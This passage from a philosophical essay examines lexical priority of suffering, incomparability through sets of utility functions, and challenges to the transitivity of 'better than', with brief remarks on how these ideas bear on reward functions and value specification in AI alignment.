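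Bergman proves the point with an example in which a pair (S, H) describes each world. S counts cases of catastrophic suffering and H records ordinary welfare. Pairs add entry by entry, worlds with a lower S rank as better, and H breaks ties. This method treats everyone equally, adds up welfare and requires choosing the highest total. Yet it ranks (1, 10^100) below (0, 0), because no amount of ordinary welfare can make up for one case of catastrophic suffering.

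The hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, give the same result. If a catastrophe has the infinite negative value −ω, adding one unit of happiness improves the total to −ω + 1, but no finite amount of happiness brings it up to zero. Two such catastrophes have the value −2ω, so they are worse than one. Calling a catastrophe "infinitely bad" in the everyday sense would lose the difference between one and two, because twice infinity would still be infinity.

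This part of Bergman's argument succeeds. One reader disputed only the word "utilitarian", replying that it means a theory on which enough good can make up for any bad. Bergman uses a thought experiment to address the separate question of whether any suffering has this priority.

Bergman imagines a perfectly rational, fully informed being who cares only about its own pleasure and suffering and has to live through every life in the world. The world that is best for this being is the best world by utilitarian standards. Bergman would refuse 70 years of the worst conceivable torture no matter how much happiness followed, and he thinks the idealised being would too. He calls this an intuition pump rather than a proof, and supports it with testimony from people with cluster headaches, some of whom have considered suicide to escape the pain.

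Some readers didn't share the intuition, and one would have taken the deal at once. Another suspected that it reflects the usual insensitivity to large numbers. Someone who refuses 10^10 years of bliss as confidently as 10^100 years may still accept some enormous but finite amount. Imagining an ideally rational chooser doesn't help much, since we still have to guess its choice with our own minds. A third suggested that it might take trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to outweigh a second of cluster headache, which would support nearly the same practical priorities without any lexical ranking.

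The most damaging reply compares one kind of suffering with another. In option A, a person lives through 70 years of suffering that no happiness can make up for, then a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. Option B shortens the extreme suffering by one hour, but the two trillion lives that follow are all filled with suffering just below the threshold. Bergman's view implies that B is better. He conceded that this was an important objection and that it had moved him somewhat towards thinking his stronger claim was wrong.

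Bergman had tried to make the threshold less abrupt by proposing that the happiness needed to make up for suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is at intensity 5 and the amount needed at intensity x is 1/(5 − x). Then 10 units are needed at 4.9 and 1,000 at 4.999, and no amount is enough at 5. A reader noted that an amount can rise without limit and never become infinite, as x² does, so needing enormous amounts of happiness doesn't make a threshold inevitable. Bergman agreed. The curve also doesn't resolve the problem with options A and B, because no amount of pain at 4.999 can outweigh pain at 5.

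### The break between neighbours

The main objection to lexical priority generalises this case. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first item in a finite series is weakly superior to the last, some item is weakly superior to the next one. They assume only that the ranking is complete and transitive.

Anyone who rejects Pummer's conclusion has to refuse a trade between two neighboring pains on his list, and that trade is the break. Suppose that two years of torture are worse than any amount of hangnail pain. Unless the break comes at the first step, some amount of the pain just below torture is at least as bad as those two years, so that amount is also worse than any amount of hangnail pain. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the break must come before the list ends. Adding more levels makes the two pains at the break more alike but doesn't remove the break.

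Strong superiority behaves differently, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show with a numerical example, adapted here to harms. Three pains have a badness of 5, 3 and 2, and each further instance of a pain adds half as much badness as the one before. However many instances there are, the totals stay below 10, 6 and 4. One instance of the worst pain is therefore worse than any number of the mildest. But neither of the two worse pains is strongly superior to the next one down, because three instances of the middle pain (5.25) are worse than one of the worst (5), and three of the mildest (3.5) are worse than one of the middle pain (3). Each is weakly superior to the next, because two instances of the worst pain (7.5) are worse than any number of the middle pain, and two of the middle pain (4.5) are worse than any number of the mildest.

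According to Knutsson, Arrhenius finds it implausible that a pain could be even weakly superior to one only marginally milder, while Rabinowicz is not worried by this. The example gives Rabinowicz some support, since it includes a pain that is weakly superior to another even though their badness differs by only 1.

However, the example works only because the badness of one more pain depends on how many there are already. Many philosophers think that people who are unaffected by a choice shouldn't affect how we compare its outcomes. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, calls this condition separability and shows that it turns weak priority into strong priority. Suppose that one good life is worse than a million slightly less good lives. Adding the same lives to both sides doesn't change the comparison, so two such lives are worse than two million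 of the others, three are worse than three million, and so on. If one life can be outweighed, any number can. So if some number of good lives can't be outweighed by slightly less good ones, a single life can't be either. The difference between the two kinds of life might be one extra second of pain. Bergman's method of adding pairs satisfies separability, so on his view the priority is strong.

Defenders of lexical priority often reply that a slight difference in the facts can make a large difference in value. Justin Klocksiem places the break in value at the point where discomfort becomes genuine pain. Erik Carlson argues that a very good life needs several kinds of good, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, and that adding a new kind can't be an arbitrarily small improvement. Dale Dorsey appeals to the importance of the projects people build their lives around. Thornley answers that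 the lives on either side of the break may still differ by only a second of pain, and that the priority remains hard to accept when we describe them that way. The defenders' reply seems stronger for friendship or freedom than for the intensity of a sensation. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz likewise find a break less believable between pleasures of slightly different intensity than between lives made up of many kinds of good.

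Another reply gives up completeness and leaves the two neighbours at the break unranked. Thornley objects, drawing on a proof by Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz, that this requires an unusual kind of incomparability. Suppose a job of 40 hours a week is worse than one of 39 hours and 59 minutes at the same pay. A pay rise for the longer job may make the two incomparable, but a larger rise will make the longer job better. On the lexical view, adding more of the slightly less good lives can make the two populations incomparable, but no further addition makes the larger population better. Mozaffar Qizilbash instead denies that the priority has to begin between any two neighbours, arguing that terms such as "serious illness" are vague.

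Thornley also argues that views without lexical priority face the same difficulty. Most of them hold that any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. Adding pain one second at a time to a turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its sorrows eventually makes the life bad overall. If the ranking is complete, the same reasoning as before implies that at some point in this sequence, a single life is better than any number of lives with one more second of pain.

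This weakens the objection, but the two cases are not quite alike. Someone who adds up welfare can explain the break in the turbulent lives. Welfare falls from slightly above zero to zero or slightly below, and multiplying it by a large number can't make it positive again. That explanation doesn't work for two pains that are both bad. Someone who holds a lexical view that satisfies separability has to claim that the step between them matters more than any number of instances of the milder pain.

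### A single number that imitates the view

A person who is willing to give up separability can get much of what lexical priority offers from a single number. One participant in the online debate about torture and dust specks proposed this formula:

utility = exp(−specks) − 1000 × (people tortured)

The first term is 1 when nobody has a speck in the eye and falls towards 0 as the number of specks grows. Any number of specks therefore lowers the score by less than 1, while one torture lowers it by 1,000, so no number of specks outweighs one torture. Between two worlds with equally many tortured people, the one with fewer specks is better. When outcomes are certain, this is exactly the lexical ranking. Debreu's proof doesn't rule out such a function here, because both quantities are whole numbers. A reward model that gives each outcome one score could in principle learn a function of this shape.

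As with the headaches that each add half as much harm as the one before, this differs from true lexical priority only under risk. If nobody else has a speck, sparing one person a speck raises utility by about 0.63, which justifies accepting a chance of torture of up to about 6 in 10,000. Sparing a vast number of people raises utility by almost 1, which justifies accepting any chance clearly below 1 in 1,000.

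A drawback of the formula is that the importance of a speck depends on how many other people have one. The first speck counts about 22,000 times as much as the eleventh. Dividing the number of specks by a trillion inside the formula slows this decline so much that the first few million specks count almost equally, but a speck's importance still depends on how many others there are.

Another participant objected that if we keep shortening the torture or making the speck nastier, enough specks must at some point outweigh the torture. Suppose that the badness of torture is proportional to its length and that 50 years has a badness of 1,000. Enough specks would then outweigh 18 days of torture, with a badness of about 0.99, but no number of specks would outweigh 19 days, with a badness of about 1.04. (Under the original formula, five specks would already be worse than the 18 days, which is a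 good reason to prefer the slower decline.) The proposer replied that every exchange rate is arbitrary in this way. Someone who says that torture is exactly as bad as N specks must also accept that one speck more or less reverses the ranking.

That reply answers the complaint that the boundary is arbitrary, but not the complaint that too much depends on it. The bounded formula handles the second complaint better than a lexical ranking with separability does, because the extra day of torture makes the outcome only about 0.05 worse. Neighbouring outcomes still differ only slightly in value, even though specks can outweigh one of them and not the other.

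## The view that some outcomes are incomparable

A lexical ranking orders every pair of outcomes, but other critics of the single scale think some pairs are incomparable. Their best-known argument starts from a small improvement to one of two very different options.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose that in Raz's choice between law and the clarinet, the legal career pays $100,000 a year, and the musical career pays only $40,000 but is much more fulfilling. Someone who knows a lot about both may judge that neither is better. If the lawyer's salary then rises by $10 a year, the legal career is better than it was before, but $10 is too little to settle the choice, so the legal career still isn't better than the musical one.

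If the original legal and musical careers were equally good, the legal career with the raise would be better than the musical career. This is because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, just as anyone taller than one of two equally tall people is taller than both. But the legal career with the raise is not better than the musical career, so the original careers were not equally good. Neither was better than the other, so they are incomparable.

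According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Raz, Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to value in the 1980s. A sceptic may suspect that $10 is too little to notice. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers versions with a huge improvement, which are less open to that objection. A raise of $20,000 is hard to overlook, yet the choice between law and music could still seem open with it.

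The usual explanation is that the careers offer different goods, money and fulfilment, with no fixed exchange rate between them. But two goods can differ in kind and still have an exchange rate, so the difference doesn't prove this. A sense of loss doesn't prove it either. Griffin noted that we can regret losing something irreplaceable even when we chose the better option, as when someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream chooses it and still regrets missing the chocolate.

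Raz also thought that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. People typically feel indignant if someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz took this to show that companionship and money are incomparable, and that anyone who disagrees isn't capable of companionship. He denied that companionship is worth more than any sum, because that would mean anyone who gave it up for money was acting against reason. His view therefore differs from one that gives companionship lexical priority.

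### Replacing one utility with a set

A set of utility functions can describe such a gap exactly. Suppose the legal career rates 4 out of 10 for fulfilment and the musical career rates 10. The person has no exact exchange rate, but thinks a point of fulfilment is worth between $5,000 and $15,000 a year. Each rate in that range gives a different utility function.

| Value of one point of fulfilment | Legal career | Musical career |
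|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 |
| $10,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| $15,000 | $160,000 | $190,000 |

One career is better than another only if it comes out ahead at every rate. Neither does here, so the careers are incomparable. A $10 raise for the lawyer doesn't change this, because the musical career is still far ahead at $15,000 a point. The legal career would need a raise of more than $30,000 to be ahead at every rate. If the person accepted only the $10,000 rate, the careers would be equally good, and an extra $10 for either one would make it better.

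In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann showed that even if a person leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, a single utility function can, under certain conditions, give the better outcome the higher number in every pair the person does rank. But the function also gives different numbers to outcomes the person has not ranked against each other, so you can't tell from the numbers alone which pairs are unranked.

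A set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some outcomes incomparable. Efe Ok gave conditions for representing a ranking of outcomes this way in 2002. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok proved that if a person's preferences over gambles satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that the person finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

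The continuity condition in this theorem requires that if a comparison holds for every gamble in a sequence, it also holds for the gamble that the sequence approaches. It does not require that some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes be exactly as good as the middle one, because the odds needed for a match may differ between the utility functions in the set. The numbers these functions assign to an outcome have no order of priority, unlike the entries in Hausner's lists.

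### Parity and permissible preferences

Philosophers disagree about what such a gap is. Raz thinks the two careers have no ranking. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that things of value can always be compared in some way, but that there are more ways to compare them than people suppose. Two things are "on a par" if neither is better and they are not equally good, yet they still stand in a positive relation to each other. Things on a par count as incomparable in the broad sense used here.

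Chang's main argument is about whether Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo down to one plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart can clearly be compared with that last sculptor. Chang holds that a slight difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

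The career example does not settle this dispute. If a raise of $30,001 makes the legal career better than the musical one, cutting that raise by $2 leaves neither career better. Chang would describe this as a change from one positive relation to another, and Raz as the loss of any relation. Both descriptions use the same set of utilities.

Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, builds a model on the idea that value depends on which attitudes are fitting. One thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. Two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. A person who prefers Bach's genius to Einstein's and a person who prefers Einstein's may then both be reasonable, and neither has missed a fact about who was greater. Different combinations of required and permissible attitudes allow 15 possible relations between two things, including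 parity.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, object to a detail of Rabinowicz's analysis. Suppose that some permissible rankings put A above B and the others tie them. Everyone must then rank A at least as high as B, so A is at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A. Normally, that would make A better than B. But on Rabinowicz's analysis A is not better, because a person may be indifferent between them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok avoid this problem by counting A as better whenever no utility function ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher.

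### What a person may choose

If a justified choice had to be at least as good as every alternative, nobody could justify choosing either career. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker rule: a person may choose any option if no available option is better. If the offers are the legal career, the same career with a $10 raise and the musical career, the rule excludes only the legal career without the raise. Chang thinks, more strictly, that a choice needs a positive relation between the options to justify it, so a person may choose freely between careers that are on a par, but not between careers that are incomparable.

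Sen's rule can also allow an option that no exchange rate recommends. Add a job in music law that pays $68,000 and rates 7 for fulfilment. At $5,000 a point it is worth $103,000, which is more than the musical career. At $15,000 a point it is worth $173,000, which is more than the legal career. Neither career is therefore better than the new job, and the rule permits choosing it. But at every rate in the range, one of the two careers is worth more, and so is a coin-flip between them. A stricter rule would allow only options that come out best on at least one utility in the set. (Both rules also face money pumps, since a person may keep swapping between incomparable options.)

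### Gaps in the spectrum

Incomparability offers a way to block the spectrum argument without treating a slight drop in intensity as more important than any length of time. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2014) lists twelve ordeals, each milder but longer than the one before. The list begins with a month of excruciating torture and ends with many years of a mosquito bite, with flu, a migraine, a sprained ankle and a bee sting near the end.

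Handfield imagines someone who thinks that most of the steps make things worse and that the mosquito bite is better than the torture, but who can't rank years of flu against a longer period of migraine. As in the small-improvement argument about careers, this person wouldn't swap either illness for the other, even for a small bonus.

The list cannot have only one gap. If the flu and the migraine were the only neighbours without a ranking, the migraine would be better than the sprained ankle, which would be better than the bee sting, which would be better than the mosquito bite. The mosquito bite would be better than the torture, and the torture would be better than all the remaining ordeals, down to the flu. By transitivity, the migraine would then be better than the flu, which contradicts the assumption that the two have no ranking. Handfield's imagined person therefore has a second gap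 elsewhere on the list. The two gaps split the ordeals into two groups, each with a best member, and neither of these is better than the other. Someone free to choose from the whole list may take either.

This lets a person keep transitivity and still say that the torture is worse than the mosquito bite. It also explains why the choice is hard in the middle of the list and easy at the ends. Handfield admits that he can't say where the gaps must fall. He replies that Temkin can't say where transitivity fails either, and that gaps are less damaging to admit.

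The durations on Handfield's list are fixed, but critics of the spectrum argument usually hold that torture is worse than hangnail pain of any length. That claim requires a much stronger kind of gap, a step at which no amount of extra time can make the milder pain worse. Extra time there can only leave the two pains unranked. Without such a step, the sequence would still lead from torture to a hangnail pain long enough to be worse.

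Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, call this "radical incommensurability" and consider it a significant drawback. Ordinarily, two incomparable options become comparable once one of them improves enough. A raise of more than $30,000 settles the choice between law and music, and it would be strange if no salary could. Thornley's objection to unranked neighbours in population ethics rests on the same point. Someone who accepts radical incommensurability between two pains that are almost alike avoids saying that the more intense one is worse than any amount of the other, but still has to explain why no amount of the other is worse.

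### Steps that are "almost better"

Parfit also used gaps to resist the Repugnant Conclusion. He imagined a series of populations, each much larger than the one before but with slightly less good lives, and denied that greater numbers could outweigh even a slight loss in quality. Taken literally, this means that adding millions of excellent lives would not make up for each life containing one second less of pleasure. It also does not explain why people make the same mistake at every step. Some people favour Bach over Einstein and others favour Einstein, but nearly everyone who considers the series judges each new population to be an improvement.

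In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) treat incomparability as a matter of degree. On their account, one outcome is better than another if all permissible orderings rank it higher. If nearly all of them do, it is "almost better", which people easily mistake for better.

Unlike "better", "almost better" isn't transitive. Suppose that a population listens to Bach all its life, a larger one to Strauss, a larger one still to the saxophonist Kenny G, and a vast one to the local army band. There are three permissible orderings, with the best population at the top:

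| Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Strauss ranks above Bach in two of the three orderings, Kenny G ranks above Strauss in two, and the army band ranks above Kenny G in two. Yet Bach ranks above the army band in all three. The orderings differ only in where on the list music turns into muzak. In all of them, no number of listeners makes up for that loss.

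The majority grows from two-thirds as the series gets longer. With 100 populations there are 99 orderings, and each population after the first ranks above the one before it in 98 of them. All 99 still rank the first population above the last. The same pattern fits Pummer's 100 levels of pain, if each ordering places the line between terrible and bearable pain at a different step.

This explains well why every step seems right, but it does not remove the break between neighbours that troubles lexical views. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that everyone with a complete ordering must treat some slight loss of quality as more important than any gain in numbers, and incomparability only allows people to disagree about which loss it is. They could let the permissible orderings have gaps of their own, but they think those gaps would need explaining. The explanation also works only if the breaks are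 spread out. If half of the permissible orderings put the break at the same step, only the other half would favour that step, and it would no longer look like a clear improvement.

### The case that everything is comparable

Incomparability seems to occur well beyond ethics. John Maynard Keynes thought that for some pairs of scientific generalisations, neither is more probable than the other and the two are not equally probable. Sen thought that some distributions of income cannot be ranked by inequality. Dorr and colleagues deny this. They argue that "better", "more probable" and every other comparative in ordinary language follow a rule of comparability. For "better", the rule is that if two things are each good to some degree, one is at least as good as the other.

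Part of their evidence is that people who hear that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's infer that Kyle's is better. If the two papers could be incomparable, the first statement could be true and the second false. A defender of incomparability might answer that speakers assume the papers are comparable. But when one paper is better written and the other more accurate, a teacher can still say that Taylor will get only an A− even if her paper is as good as Kyle's, and nobody will object that the teacher has assumed too much.

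Their other argument starts from the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Suppose a series of clarinet careers differ only in salary, each paying $10 a year more than the last. If some of them are good and some aren't, a good one must be next to one that isn't good. According to the small-improvement argument, some legal career should be incomparable with both. But if the legal career is good, it is better than the clarinet career that isn't, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the clarinet career that is. Either way, it is comparable with one of the two.

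Defenders of gaps could make an exception at the border of "good", but the same reasoning applies at the borders of "very good" and "extremely good", and people can draw those borders almost anywhere. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to this argument and defends the possibility of gaps.

One possible answer uses the set of utilities and supposes that a career is good only if it is good at every exchange rate. A career that is good at every rate is better than one that is good at none, so the principle holds in clear cases. It can fail only when the second career is good at some rates but not at others. This explains much of the principle's appeal, but not all of it. Dorr and colleagues point out that a happy person still seems happier than someone who is neither happy nor unhappy, and that looks like the sort of case in which the principle is supposed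 to fail.

Dorr and colleagues must reject one of the small-improvement argument's premises to resist it. They suggest that people who say neither career is better may mean only that neither is definitely better, just as they might call a borderline case neither bald nor not bald. Alternatively, the standard of comparison may shift during the argument. A hiring committee can call two candidates' CVs equally good without believing that one more term of teaching would have put either ahead. Law and music are equally good by that loose standard, and $10 makes no difference. But the careers need not be equal by a standard strict enough to count $10 as an improvement.

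The shift in standards is a convincing explanation when the raise is $10, but less so when it is $20,000, because people have a raise that large in mind throughout. For large raises, the reply has to depend on vagueness. Also, if every pair of careers has a ranking, there is an exact salary above which the legal career is better, even if nobody can find it. Dorr and colleagues accept this, and think it no stranger than the idea that a single cent can separate a good career from one that isn't good. People who find that idea incredible will still accept the small-improvement argument.

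Dorr and colleagues' case is also about what ordinary words mean. They allow that people can define relations that leave some pairs unranked, as logicians do when they call one claim at least as strong as another only if it entails the other. Pareto dominance and agreement across a set of utilities are also relations of this kind. A developer could use either one in an AI system even if Dorr and colleagues are right, but should not assume that it captures everything people mean by "better".

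### Value pluralism in writing on AI alignment

Critics of using a single score to rank outcomes in AI alignment often appeal to value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to the others. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that utility functions do not account for the possibility that human values are incommensurable, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than aim to match the preferences of a user or of humanity as a whole. They add that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

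Incomparability supports only part of this conclusion. A developer who accepts that preferences have gaps could represent them with a set of utility functions and still try to satisfy them. The move from preferences to standards depends more on the paper's claims that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

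*The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes more broadly that no method which aims an AI system at a fixed formal statement of values, such as a reward function, written principles or learned preferences, can make it reliably aligned as it becomes more capable and independent. One of the paper's three grounds is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's pluralism, the view that basic values conflict and have no common measure. The others are that facts about behaviour don't entail how anyone ought to behave, and that any statement of values will fit badly in situations its writers did not foresee.

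The argument from pluralism is a reasonable objection to a reward that gives every outcome one number. It does not apply to every formal statement of values, because a set of utilities is also one, and it leaves two outcomes unranked when the utilities disagree about which is better.

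## The view that "better than" is not transitive

Opponents of transitivity accept every step of the spectrum argument but still hold that no amount of mild pain is worse than torture. If both judgments are right, "worse than" is not transitive.

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, supports both judgments with questions he has put to thousands of people. He first asks whether it would be better, for them or someone they love, to have a pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He then describes two very long lives, one with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture that the person later forgets, and the other with 16 bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95% of people choose the shorter pain in the first case and the life without torture in the second, no matter how long the lives last. The first question doesn't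 specify how intense the pains are, so the answer seems to apply at every point from torture down to one extra mosquito bite a month.

These polls are informal, and they can't rule out Voorhoeve's explanation that people ignore small differences in intensity. But they suggest that the two judgments are common and firmly held.

Like Rachels, Temkin used to argue that transitivity is false, but he now calls his earlier claims "too strong". He thinks he has shown only that transitivity and the two judgments can't all be true, and that giving up any of them has deeply implausible implications. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who saves each falling ball by dropping another.

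### Different factors in different comparisons

Temkin explains how transitivity could fail by contrasting two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on what that outcome is like. Each outcome could then have a number for its goodness, and "better than" would be transitive because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter, or how much they matter, can depend on what we compare the outcome with. For example, when we compare two pains of nearly equal intensity, it seems right to multiply intensity by duration. When comparing torture with a mosquito bite, most people ask instead how badly each would affect the person's life.

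In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz retells a similar experience Temkin had when buying a fireplace. An $800 fireplace seemed worth the money, and a more comfortable one seemed worth another $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace. One could also conclude that one of these judgments was mistaken.

A more serious example comes from population ethics. Many people think it is good to make existing people happier, but neither good nor bad to add happy people. Temkin imagines ten billion people who can stay as they are (X) or bring a second group of ten billion into existence in one of two ways (Y or Z). Each number is the level of well-being of each person in a group, and all these lives are well worth living.

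| Outcome | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | does not exist |
| Y | 1,100 | 800 |
| Z | 800 | 1,100 |

Y is better than X because the existing people are better off in Y, and X is better than Z because they are worse off in Z. By transitivity, Y should be better than Z. But if the only choice is between Y and Z, the second group will exist either way, so its welfare counts as much as the first group's. Y and Z are then equally good.

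In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield objects that arguments of this kind change the available options from one comparison to the next. Temkin compares X, Y and Z two at a time, as if the third were unavailable. Handfield thinks the important question is whether the ranking is transitive within one fixed set of options, and judgments about different sets can't answer it. Temkin replies that people need to carry comparisons from one choice to another. Someone who has learned that apples are better than bananas, and bananas better than carrots, expects to know how apples compare with carrots. Handfield thinks losing this inference is much less serious than losing transitivity within a set.

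Handfield's objection works for the population example but not for the pain spectrum. Most people's judgments about torture and hangnails don't depend on whether the pains in between are also available.

Handfield also argues that comparison-dependent value can leave some outcomes unranked instead of ranking them in a circle. He calls one object "more fleepish" than another if it is at least two inches taller. This relation is transitive, but it doesn't rank objects whose heights differ by only one inch, so no object has a degree of fleepishness of its own. If outcomes likewise have no fixed degree of goodness, then "better than" must either run in a circle or leave some pairs unranked. Otherwise, we could number the outcomes from worst to best and use the numbers as degrees of goodness. Handfield prefers to leave some pairs unranked, partly because many philosophers already accept such gaps.

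### Is transitivity part of what "better" means?

John Broome thinks that "better than" has to be transitive, because "better" means "more good" and transitivity is part of the meaning of "more ... than".

An example in Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, fits this view. Suppose that one chess grandmaster regularly beats a second, the second regularly beats a third, and the third regularly beats the first. Regularly beating someone doesn't by itself make a player better than them, so "is a better player than" isn't cyclic here, because a player's strength depends on results against all sorts of opponents.

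But transitivity may not hold for every comparative. Temkin imagines calling one thing "larger" than another if it is taller or heavier. A could then be larger than B because it is taller, B larger than C because it is heavier, and C larger than A because it is taller. This is a strange use of the word, since two things could each be larger than the other, but Pummer thinks the example shows that transitivity may depend on which adjective we use.

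Pummer's stronger reply is about reasons. Suppose someone has to cause either two years of torture or a vast period of hangnail pain. If one outcome is better, there is more reason to cause it, and whether the torture is better may depend on whether "better than" is transitive. If transitivity were only a matter of how we choose to use a word, that choice could determine which pain there is more reason to cause, which is absurd. This reply seems right. Broome may be correct about English, but we would still need to ask whether our reasons can form a cycle.

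### The spectrum argument without transitivity

Pummer nevertheless accepts transitivity and argues that denying it doesn't solve the problem. The Tradeoffs premise in the original argument compares each pain with its neighbour. Pummer replaces it with Tradeoffs*, which compares both neighbours with a third, fixed pain. Under Tradeoffs*, if some number of years at one intensity is worse than the fixed pain, then some much larger number of years at a slightly lower intensity is also worse than it.

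Let the fixed pain be two years of torture, at level 1 of 100. Three years of torture are worse than two. By Tradeoffs*, some number of years at level 2 is also worse than two years of torture, and so is some number of years at level 3. After 99 steps, at level 100, some number of years of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. This is the original conclusion, but every comparison is with the same two years of torture. Someone who gives up transitivity therefore still has to reject one of the premises.

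Anyone who rejects the conclusion because of Tradeoffs* must hold that there is a last level at which enough years are worse than two years of torture. Suppose it is level 40. Then some long period at level 40 is worse than the torture, and a longer period at level 41 is worse than that period at level 40, but no period at level 41 is worse than the torture.

One can consistently accept Tradeoffs and reject Tradeoffs*, but Pummer finds this very implausible. People accept Tradeoffs because they think a barely perceptible drop in intensity can't matter more than every possible increase in duration. That reasoning seems just as plausible when we compare each of the two pains with torture as when we compare them with each other.

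An opponent of transitivity may answer that Tradeoffs* seems plausible only to people who already believe in transitivity. Pummer replies that the step from Tradeoffs to Tradeoffs* assumes much less. It concerns only pains of nearly equal intensity, and it is attractive because it treats like cases alike. A better answer uses the Essentially Comparative View. If intensity matters more when two pains are far apart, it must begin to decide the comparison with torture at some point on the list.

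This answer makes the refusal coherent, but it weakens the case for denying transitivity. That view was attractive because it seemed to avoid the break between neighbours that troubles lexical views. A break remains between levels 40 and 41, although it now appears only when we compare them with torture. Pummer concludes that the spectrum argument gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity.

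### Mixing good and bad experiences

Nebel (2018) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* that the reasoning against transitivity also undermines the division of outcomes into good, bad and neutral. Opponents of transitivity might still hope to keep this division, because people would then know to choose a good outcome over a bad one, even if "better than" formed a cycle among the good outcomes.

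Nebel describes a series of 26 lives. The first contains one year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. Each later life has slightly milder pain than the one before, lasting twice as long, and slightly more intense pleasure, lasting half as long. The last life contains about 34 million years of mild pain and three years of ecstasy.

Opponents of transitivity accept reasoning that implies each life in the series is worse than the one before. But they also think that no amount of mild pain is as bad as agony and no amount of mild pleasure is as good as ecstasy. They should therefore judge that the first life is bad and the last is good. Somewhere in the series, a life that isn't good must then come just before a good one, and the good life would be the worse of the two.

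Nebel considers this impossible, because anything better than a good thing must itself be good. The only other option for opponents of transitivity is to claim that nothing is good or bad, which Nebel calls absurd. Nebel also argues that treating some neighbouring lives as on a par doesn't help. This argument uses the stronger principle that a good thing is better than anything comparable that isn't good, which is similar to the principle Dorr and colleagues use against gaps.

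Temkin suggests that an adjective and its comparative may follow different criteria. Adding many hairs to a head while spreading them a little less evenly could make it hairier. After enough such changes, the head might have a six-inch bald spot and no longer count as hairy. Nebel finds this hard to believe, because if extra hair helps make a head hairier, it should also help make it hairy.

Nebel's argument is closely related to Pummer's. If a good life is better than a neutral life, such as one spent unconscious, then calling lives good or bad compares them all with the same fixed point. An opponent of transitivity could therefore reject Nebel's principle and Tradeoffs* for the same reason. But Nebel's principle is harder to give up. Without it, a person might have good reason to want one outcome and good reason to prefer a second outcome to it, but no good reason to want the second. Nebel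 doubts that anyone could even have such a combination of desires.

### Preferences with no score behind them

A function that compares two outcomes directly, without scoring either one, can still represent preferences that run in a circle. Let f(x, y) be positive when x is better than y and zero when they are equally good, with f(y, x) = −f(x, y). If every outcome has a score, we can use the difference between the two scores as f. The differences around any loop then cancel out:

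f(x, y) + f(y, z) + f(z, x) = 0

If x is better than y, y is better than z, and z is better than x, no set of scores can match even the direction of all three comparisons. The differences between the scores of x and y, y and z, and z and x, each taken as the first minus the second, always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

This doesn't mean that the values of f are arbitrary or that the outcomes change. Handfield defines one object as "more ertnog" than another if it is at least two inches taller or, when their heights differ by less than that, if it is heavier. Muñoz gives three objects with fixed heights and weights that form a cycle: A is 11 inches tall and weighs 5 pounds, B is 12 inches and 4 pounds, and C is 13 inches and 3 pounds. A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because in each pair the heights differ by only one inch and the first object is heavier.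 But C is more ertnog than A because it is two inches taller.

In a reply to Ingmar Persson, Temkin continued to attribute failures of transitivity to the Essentially Comparative View. The ertnog example shows that they can also come from the rule for combining several fixed measurements. Muñoz applies this idea to a series of 100 populations. The first has 10^11 people with a welfare of 100 each. Each later population is ten times larger but has one point less welfare per person, so the last has 10^110 people with a welfare of 1. Under the rule in this example, the population with the higher total welfare is better, unless the average welfare levels are 99 points apart, in which case the one with the higher average is better.

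By this rule, each population is better than the one before, yet the first is better than the last. The rule also has the kind of break that Pummer's argument predicts, because the 99th population is better than the first but the 100th is worse than the first.

### Choosing from a circle

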